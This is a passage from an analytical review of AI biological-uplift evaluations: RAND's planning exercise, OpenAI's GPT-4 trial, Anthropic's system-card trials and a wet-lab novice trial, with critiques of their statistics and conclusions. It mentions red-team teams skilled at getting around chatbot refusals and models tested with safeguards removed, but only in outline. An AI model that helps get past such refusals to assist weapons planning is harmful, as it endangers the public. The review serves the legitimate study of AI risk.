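That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on very few teams, and RAND graded the black cell differently from the others. The black cell started late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. Subtracting half a point would put the black cell at about 4.7, below the best red cell but still well above the other teams in its scenario. Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the black cell seems to have done well because its members read the scientific literature carefully, rather than because of the model or their skill at getting around refusals.

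RAND did not run a crimson cell without access to an LLM. The low crimson scores could mean that LLMs did not help people without a background in biology, or that these people would have done even worse without them. The exercise therefore does not show whether LLMs helped the people who had the most to learn from them.

### Refusals

The models had their ordinary safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users said they went back to search engines as a result. LLM B discussed an attack more readily, but it gave useful answers in small pieces and made errors that its users had to check. One cell that said it got the information it needed from LLM B wrote the lowest-scoring of the 12 plans.

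RAND had given every cell a short guide to working with an AI assistant, including advice on getting round refusals, but some cells still struggled, so the researchers added the black cell. Its members knew how to get past refusals but still relied mainly on published papers, which suggests that refusals were not the only obstacle. But this was one team using one model, and Mouton and colleagues did not test retrained models or models without safeguards.

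### What a graded plan measures

Grading a plan tests whether a team can find information, choose an approach that fits its resources, and make the biological and operational parts work together, but not whether the team could carry the plan out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised this objection to RAND's preliminary report in November 2023. DailyAI quotes him asking whether someone who had saved some time on searching would know how to do the laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only planning and expect execution to be harder.

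A model that was good at diagnosing failed procedures would also gain little credit in an exercise where nobody tried anything.

The RAND exercise also had a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails and the results cannot separate people close to success from those far from it. With a satisfactory plan as the endpoint, zero of four cells succeeded without an LLM and zero of eight succeeded with one. If an LLM raised a cell's chance of writing a satisfactory plan from zero to one in five, that would be alarming, but all eight cells with access would still fail about 17% of the time.

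The nine-point scale reduces this problem, because the scores of all 15 plans ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. However, these are differences among plans that the experts expected to fail. Raising a plan's score from 2 to 4 might not change the chance of a successful attack at all, while raising it from 6 to 8 might change that chance a great deal. The exercise covers only the lower part of the scale, so a model that adds nothing there might still help a more capable team remove the last serious flaws from its plan.

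Later planning trials have had the same difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned with Beam and ten with another model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam's developer acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Scores of zero do limit how much a model could have raised the average. But with ten people in a group, a model that lifted three novices in ten above zero would produce at most one non-zero score about 15% of the time. A plan that just missed its first point on the rubric also scores the same as an empty page. Floor effects occur in laboratory trials too, and Hong and colleagues lost statistical power because far fewer people than they expected finished the core laboratory work.

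One remedy is to grade the parts of a plan separately, which Mouton and colleagues recommend for future exercises. Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon, had experts score each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimate the probability of success for each stage and for the whole plan. Separate scores can show help with one stage even when another stage would make the plan fail, but the probabilities are still only the experts' opinions.

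### The claims made for the result

RAND's public statements changed considerably within three months. In October 2023, when the preliminary report appeared, the RAND newsletter item *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) described chatbot answers that could assist in planning an attack. It left open whether these answers went beyond what people could already find online. The January 2024 study addressed that question with scored plans and a control arm. Mouton and colleagues again found troubling answers in the chat logs, but judged that they generally matched information already on the internet.

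RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) goes further than the study, stating that existing LLMs "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Mouton and colleagues do claim that attack planning lay beyond the models' "capability frontier", but they add that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that RAND had probably overstated its result, because it drew a conclusion about the risk of an attack from an exercise in writing plans. He made a similar complaint about a trial OpenAI published around the same time. He also criticised RAND for not naming the models, since readers could not tell whether the result would hold for models with other characteristics. He thought that reducing each plan to a number discarded useful information,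 because the cells might have failed for different reasons, and comparing those reasons could show where safeguards would help most.

The true effect of LLM access could have been positive even though the 12 plans in RAND's exercise showed a small negative one. This is a better objection than Walsh's statistical one, which is that the same differences in score could have become significant with many more participants. In RAND's exercise, plans made with LLMs scored slightly lower, so a larger exercise with the same difference would have shown that LLMs made plans worse. Walsh also credits RAND with letting teams choose their own approach to four scenarios, which makes its result easier to generalise than that of a trial built around one scenario.

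Mouton and colleagues offer three explanations for the null result. The participants may have been poor imitations of real attackers, the design of the exercise may have prevented anyone from writing a viable plan, or planning a biological attack may simply be very hard. Either of the first two could have produced a null result however capable the models were. To support the third, the researchers cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. They give this share as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.017%. Because few groups may have tried such attacks, the database cannot show how much of their rarity is due to the difficulty of planning them.

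We think the narrow conclusions hold. Eight teams using 2023 chatbots with safeguards failed to write a plan that experts considered satisfactory, and the chatbots did not improve the average plan by much more than a point, at least for teams like these. The claim about a capability frontier is weaker, because the internet-only teams failed too and the exercise cannot distinguish the limits of the models from those of the participants and the design. The newsletter's claim that LLMs could not help anyone plan an attack does not follow from the results, and neither does any estimate of the risk that someone will carry one out.

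The result is also old, and other researchers at RAND have since reached different conclusions about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND published nine measures to prevent a large-scale AI-assisted attack in August 2026, including controls on biological tools and datasets and on access to materials, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

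## Trials run by AI developers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published a planning trial in January 2024, the same month as RAND's. It had 100 participants, each working alone, and came closer than RAND's to finding an effect. Anthropic has since run smaller trials with much stronger models and reported larger gains. But most of the evidence in the system cards of late 2026 (the test reports that developers publish with new models) comes from exercises with no control arm, and much of it comes from tests with no human participants.

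### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts and 50 students. The experts had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well.

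Gryphon Scientific, which also helped design RAND's exercise, wrote five research tasks, one for each of five stages in creating and using a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a real weapon. Participants did the tasks in random order in supervised sessions of up to five hours. All but two finished, typically in about three hours.

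An expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a rubric, without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the score. Accuracy measured whether the answer contained all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it contained the details needed to carry them out. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

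Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. The average gains for students were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no clear effect on originality, time taken or how difficult participants found the tasks. It also warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the length of chatbot answers, since people searching the web do not write down every detail they find.

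The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version with its safeguards, so these numbers do not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students. By one of OpenAI's counts, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

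Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. Including them is right for measuring the effect of access, but it makes the average gain smaller than the gain among those who used the model.

### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It used the correction because it had compared the two arms separately for each measure, task and group, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. For accuracy alone, five tasks and two groups make ten comparisons, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Counting all five measures would make 50 comparisons and lower it to 0.001.

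Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people per arm, a single one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for ten comparisons, the difference has to be nearly one standard deviation for the same chance of detection.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have tested it that way. He wrote that the correction for multiple comparisons protects against searching many unplanned comparisons for a significant result, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate. Walsh notes that without the correction, the trial would have counted as evidence that a chatbot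 could help someone create a biological threat.

Marcus is right that a single test of total accuracy needs no correction, provided that the researchers choose it before they see the results. Marcus chose his test afterwards, so it does not meet that condition, and he himself called for a larger trial with a single pre-registered test.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern, although only a 10 meant full success. On all five tasks, more experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins landing the same way up, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 arm happened to contain abler people, it would have tended to lead on every task. Marcus also pointed to a task on which four of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and one of 25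 without it, a risk ratio of 4. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time.

OpenAI conceded that the usual statistical methods guard against false alarms, while a warning system for dangerous models should prioritize avoiding missed dangers. The trial is best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 gave experts modest help with written answers. It cannot show whether that help mattered, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

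### Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reported a much larger gain in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It recruited groups of eight to ten people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had one of the two Claude models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

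The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic does not explain in the card how it assigned people to groups, or whether the graders knew who had used a model.

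The text also does not define the "±", which makes a large difference with groups this small. If it is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.8. If it is already a 95% interval around each average, the ratio's interval is roughly 1.4 to 4.4. If it is a standard error, the interval is about 0.8 to 7.6, and the trial does not establish that the model helped. All three intervals include 2.8, the highest ratio Anthropic considered compatible with acceptable risk.

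Anthropic later presented this trial as an update to RAND's null result with 2023 chatbots, arguing that models had become substantially better. They had, but the trials also differed in design. RAND's participants worked in teams for seven weeks, with the models' safeguards on. RAND's experts judged whether a whole plan was feasible, while Deloitte's rubric gave marks for key steps. A plan with one fatal flaw could therefore score 63% on a rubric of steps and still rate near the bottom of RAND's scale.

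### From a rubric to an uplift ratio

To build a rubric, experts list what a good plan must contain and assign points to each item. Graders add up the points each plan earns and divide by the maximum. The researchers average these scores within each arm and divide the model arm's average by the control arm's. The result is a ratio of average scores and can be mistaken for a risk ratio, which is calculated from the share of people in each arm who succeed.

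Rubric scores have no natural zero, so the ratio between two groups' average scores depends on which items the rubric includes. Suppose that 20 of a rubric's 100 points are for basic facts that everyone finds. If the two groups average 25 and 63 points, the ratio is about 2.5. If the experts had left those 20 points out, the same plans would average 5 and 43 points out of 80, and the ratio would be 8.6 with no change in the model. Rubrics do change between trials. Anthropic's figure of 1.53 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is based on a rubric that Deloitte had updated.

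The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. In the Opus 4 trial, the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. The trial therefore could not have reached the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, though Anthropic had also set an alternative threshold in raw points.

The bigger problem is that a given ratio of marks is compatible with almost any ratio of success probabilities. If a plan has ten essential steps, and a group's average mark is also its chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, then a group averaging 25% would write a flawless plan about once in a million attempts, and a group averaging 63% about once in a hundred. The second group would be some 10,000 times as likely to succeed, although its marks are only 2.5 times as high. But if the model helps with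 nine of the steps and everyone still fails at the tenth, the marks could be the same and neither group would ever succeed.

### Virology trials with experts

In its next series of trials, Anthropic gave trained biologists a harder task, writing a complete laboratory protocol for producing a challenging virus. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric listing 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable. Ten participants could use the model and 11 had only the internet. The table compares the results with those of two earlier models. Each control average is the corresponding score divided by the reported ratio.

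| Model | Average score with the model | Control average | Reported uplift | Critical failures out of 18, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Both arms had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two days in the Opus 4 trial. The control group did better with the extra time, so Anthropic rightly divided each model's score by the average of its own control group. If it had used the Opus 4 control group for both, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4. Anthropic had pre-registered a ratio above 2 as an important signal of increasing capability. The Opus 4.5 ratio of 1.97 was below that threshold, but a result from 21 people can't be distinguished from a ratio slightly above 2.

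Critical failures are more informative than scores because they bear more directly on whether a protocol would work. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the average score rose by about a third. If the 18 critical failures were equally likely and independent, the fall in their average number from 8.36 to 5.8 would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 1,100. The real failures are surely not independent, since a careful writer avoids several at once. Still, the calculation shows that a modest rise in score can accompany a large proportional rise in the chance of success, even while almost every protocol remains unworkable. Anthropic adds that success at writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success at carrying it out.

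Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence. Each had 16 hours over three days. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The rubric had 96 points and the same number of possible critical failures.

Anthropic states that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but it gives the average scores only in a chart. On one reading of the chart, the averages are 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. An online summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives a control average of 0.27, which would make the ratio about 2.4. The chart also includes results from the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so the two control averages may come from different groups.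 The control group for the Mythos Preview trial had only six members.

The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best had two critical failures, and all but two of the participants had at least four. In the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. The Mythos Preview group's average was below that threshold, but by then Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8 because scientists had already published the protocol in question. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the threshold, but changing it as models approach it makes it a poor record of their progress.

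The results do not improve steadily from one model to the next. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 according to the Mythos Preview card and 5.8 according to the earlier card. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, which may have helped. Differences between small groups of biologists could also explain a gap of about one failure.

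Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, as an agent with additional tools. Five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than participants using the same model. On this task, doctoral-level biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write without them. The comparison did not cover physical work, but it suggests that a test without people is a reasonable substitute for a human trial when the output is a document.

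In a second exercise, which the Mythos Preview card calls an "uplift trial", ten biologists drafted plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. All ten had access to the model, and Anthropic describes no control group. Graders judged how much the model had helped and found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This result rests on the graders' judgement rather than a measured difference between participants with and without the model.

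### Small panels, red teams and simulated laboratories

The card for Anthropic's next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, contains only one exercise with a control arm. Seven chemists with doctorates worked on a chemical weapons task with access to the model, and three others worked on it with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift, but the text gives no scores. In another exercise, five teams of three, all using the model, planned biological attack scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

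The result that worried Anthropic most came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using LLMs, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge.

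Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs for Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the two specialist pairs scored slightly higher overall, though the best generalist pair beat one of them on every measure. With so few pairs, one strong biologist can change the ranking. Every pair had access to the model, so neither exercise measured how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. Anthropic relied on opinion instead. Graders of the first exercise estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and seven of nine participants in the second thought it would have been impossible.

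Trials have moved away from control arms partly because the question has changed. Anthropic already treats these models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so another comparison of novices with and without a model would be unlikely to change its safeguards. It now asks whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. A specialist is a more useful comparison for that question than the internet, and specialists are hard to recruit in large numbers.

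OpenAI found in 2024 that human trials were expensive, mainly because of security requirements and the number of participants and hours required. Anthropic has run its human trials on earlier versions of its models because trials take too long to run on the final version, and it relies on automated tests to show that the two versions are similar.

The Mythos 5.1 card reports no controlled human trial. Besides the crop exercise, its evidence comes from red-teaming and from tests of the model alone. In red-teaming, people probe a model for dangerous abilities and rate what they find. In one test of the model alone, it designed biological sequences and predicted how well they would function, and Anthropic compared its scores with those of 57 people who had done the same task.

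OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests of GPT-6.2 Astra alone. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments would support. In another, it devised new methods for computational biology. In the third, it planned and ran a simulated laboratory experiment on harmless organisms, with no human help once it had started. The experiment would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result in the simulation would be cause for concern. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get dangerous new ideas from a version without safeguards, and judged it weak at combining known concepts into novel threats.

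Developers can run tests without human participants on the final model, repeat them cheaply, and avoid the risk that users' lack of skill will mask the model's abilities. But these tests don't measure how well people can use the model's help, which uplift trials were meant to add. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61% on difficult virology questions on which experts average about 22%. SecureBio excluded questions that the model refused to answer, and notes that the scores therefore do not describe the help available to ordinary users.

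Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind. Once scores are that high, a test can neither rule out a dangerous ability nor distinguish one strong model from another. A simulated laboratory leaves more room for failure, but its results predict real laboratory work only if simulated experiments fail for the same reasons as real ones.

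### The Mythos 5.1 assessment and its critics

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons. The model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to build on a user's assumptions instead of questioning them, offered overly optimistic plans, and sometimes misrepresented what scientific papers had found. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its mistakes. The biology experts gave it a median usefulness score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. Two of three chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

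Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but considered the evidence thin. The conclusion rests largely on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts. In the chemistry ratings, for example, three people using the same model disagreed about whether it was nearly as good as a specialist or no better than a web search.

The reviewers also suspected that the sequence-design test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use tools for up to two hours and had a budget of a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the humans' time was worth two to ten times as much as the model's budget. Finally, they objected that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before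 release.

Anthropic's card predates these criticisms and addresses them only in part. Anthropic ran a longer version of the design test, with a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and reports from previous attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. Because both the time and the material changed, the improvement does not show how much the larger budget helped, but it shows that the shorter test had not reached the model's limit. The conclusion rests mainly on the model's weaknesses, and Anthropic acknowledges that these were probably more pronounced in the version its red-teamers used, which had its safeguards removed, than in the released model. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

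Several outside organisations designed or graded individual tests, but Anthropic reports no outside review of the case as a whole. Time pressure does not fully excuse the lack of one, because SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

All these objections matter more because the conclusion is negative. If a few experts using an imperfect version had found that the model could replace a specialist, the finding would be alarming despite the small panel. Their negative finding is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do so, since better users or a better version might have succeeded.

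### Which developers publish human trials

In a 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute counted one human uplift trial, Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. It counted none from DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The count leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial, so it seems to cover only the models that were current at the time.

Anthropic has since published the virology trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview and a brief account of the chemistry trial for Mythos 5. None of the tests that Turner quotes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card compares people with and without the model. The position of the other five companies appears not to have changed. Outside the seven, the makers of Beam published their planning trial in 2026, but it compared two models with each other.

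## Trials in a working laboratory

The trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic all ended with a written answer or plan. Few groups have asked novices to do physical laboratory work with and without an AI model, and only one published trial is both large and long. Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues reported the results in February 2026.

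### The Active Site trial

The trial accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, the control arm averaged 4.4 and the LLM arm 5.0. Although the 153 participants had little laboratory experience, they were not typical members of the public. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences or engineering. Those who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population norm of 100.

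Participants attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of genetic material. Together, these tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that it is also simpler to produce than some viruses that cause disease.

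Participants could work on several tasks at once, but everyone started with the measuring task, and only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce the virus. The last task opened in session 23.

Participants in the LLM arm had access to models without safety classifiers. At first these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and they got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The control arm had the internet but no LLMs.

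Participants submitted samples under code names so that the assessors would not learn who had used a model. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment or analysis collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. The main analysis includes all 153 participants, whether or not they kept attending.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

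### Who finished

The pre-registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more completion in the LLM arm would have made the two rates nearly equal. The trial provides no evidence that the models raised the completion rate, but the confidence interval does not rule out that they doubled it.

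| Task | Internet only | LLM and internet | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 |
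| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 |

The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a *p*-value of 0.059. That value comes from a one-sided test, which tested only for benefit from the model. A two-sided test would roughly double the *p*-value.

Hong and colleagues had also planned a supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended nearly every session or finished all five tasks early. In that group, 79.7% of the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control arm (*p* = 0.025). They conclude that the models improved performance on this task, which is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. They tested four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task to reflect a distinct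 skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, which this result does not meet. Restricting the analysis to people who kept attending also loses some of the protection of randomisation, because having a model may affect who stays.

Active Site argues that single tasks can reveal differences that the full workflow cannot, because their success rates are closer to 50%. Of the five tasks, only cell culture had a success rate near 50%. Most people in both arms passed the first measuring task, so its risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 however good the models were. In each of the other three tasks, fewer than one person in five succeeded.

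The LLM arm's better result in virus production may be partly due to more of its participants finishing cell culture. In the control arm, 42 people finished cell culture and nine went on to produce the virus, compared with 53 and 14 in the LLM arm. If people in the LLM arm had gone from cell culture to virus production at the control arm's rate, about 11 would have succeeded, so the larger number who reached the task could account for about half of the gap.

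The same few participants tended to succeed at all three tasks. Active Site explains the low completion rate by treating the chance of finishing all three as the product of the chances of finishing each, which is correct only if success at one task is independent of success at the others. Multiplying the rates in the table would give 1.2% for the control arm and 2.0% for the LLM arm, but 6.6% and 5.2% actually finished. Ability seems to be part of the reason, since participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. How much the models helped did not noticeably depend on a participant's score.

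Five of the nine control participants who produced the virus had also assembled the DNA, compared with four of the 14 in the LLM arm who produced it. The models may have helped some people produce the virus who could not assemble the DNA even with help, but with such small numbers the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers changed some of the rules after the trial began. On the second day they lowered the standard for moving on from the measuring task, because so few participants had met the original one. After the trial they cut the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach it. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made the last two changes before anyone on the analysis team knew which arm a participant was in,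 so they could not have chosen those changes to favour a result.

### Time saved and the pooled estimate

The analysis plan, which the team registered after the trial had started but before unblinding, included exploratory comparisons of how long people took. The LLM arm finished cell culture about six days sooner on average (95% confidence interval: one to 11 days). This average counts anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so the difference reflects both how often and how quickly people succeeded, and is not separate evidence of speed. Among participants who succeeded at cell culture, the median number of attempts was three in the LLM arm and four in the other arm.

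The median participant in the LLM arm passed the first measuring task after about two days, compared with three in the control arm. The LLM arm was not significantly faster on the harder tasks. Participants divided their time among several tasks, so the time they took to finish one also depended on which they chose to do first.

Hong and colleagues later added the analysis that produced the trial's best-known figure, because so few people had succeeded. They combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, starting with mild assumptions about how large an effect could be and updating them with the data. The model allows for differences in skill and task difficulty, but they assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so a strong result on one task raises the estimate for the others.

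For a typical task of this kind, the model's estimate of the risk ratio is 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. For completing the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues fitted four versions of the model, chose the one that best predicted held-out results, and reported that all four gave similar pooled estimates. This reduced the risk of choosing a model because its result was convenient. But the model turned an observed ratio of 0.79 for the core tasks into an estimate of 1.32 by borrowing from individual tasks where the LLM arm did better. That adjustment is an improvement only if help with cell culture is a sign of help with DNA assembly, and the trial gives little reason to think it is. The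 upper limit of 2.62 is more useful than the central estimate because it indicates that a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

### Partial progress as a further surrogate

When few people finish, it is natural to ask how far the others got. The team had pre-registered a milestone for each task except the first, an easier target on the way to success. Converting the published percentages into numbers of people gives the following:

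| Task | Internet: reached milestone | Internet: succeeded | LLM: reached milestone | LLM: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 42 | 58 | 53 |
| DNA assembly | 18 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Virus production | 10 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

These numbers allow a rough check of whether an earlier measure predicts a later one equally well in both arms, which no uplift trial can check for attacks. In DNA assembly, 78% of the control participants who reached the milestone went on to succeed, compared with 55% in the LLM arm. The LLM arm was four people ahead at the milestone and two behind at the end, so anyone judging the models by the milestone would have got the direction of the effect wrong. In cell culture, the milestone predicted success about equally well in both arms. The groups are too small to establish that the DNA assembly milestone predicts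 success differently in each arm, but the results show that a lead at an intermediate stage can disappear by the end.

In the LLM arm, four more people succeeded at virus production than reached the milestone. People could succeed without reaching the milestone because the two were judged by different properties of the sample, and the researchers had lowered only the threshold for success.

In a more detailed, exploratory analysis of the last four tasks, the LLM arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 steps, all except the final step of DNA assembly. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17, which matches the 17 steps in the three core tasks alone.

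The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. A person must pass the first three steps of a task to reach the fourth, so an early lead tends to carry through. The result is closer to four comparisons than to 22. Hong and colleagues allowed for this with a second Bayesian model, which compares the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that the AI models helped people get further.

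Some of the early steps are also weak signs of progress. The first step in each task was the participant's own report of having started. Another step credited participants with requesting the correct materials for DNA assembly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the participants' notebooks that many of them had also requested the wrong materials and later used those.

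Partial progress is a surrogate for completing the tasks, and completing them with a harmless virus is itself a surrogate for completing them with a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, which would matter if an attacker had more than eight weeks. This is plausible when the main obstacles come early, such as finding a method and choosing supplies. If the last step is the hardest, a model may help people get further without helping them finish. A longer trial that followed participants until they finished or gave up could distinguish these possibilities.

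### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median of the 77 forecasters expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the LLM arm to complete the core tasks.

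The trial contradicts part of this expectation. The forecasters expected 27% of novices with a model to succeed, but only four of 77 did, which is compatible with a success rate of about 2% to 13%. The expected gain of 15 percentage points is also well above the upper limit of 6.9 points. The forecast of 12% for the control arm is compatible with the data, and so is the ratio between the two forecasts, 2.25. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with a model would finish, but the trial does not show that they overestimated the models' relative effect.

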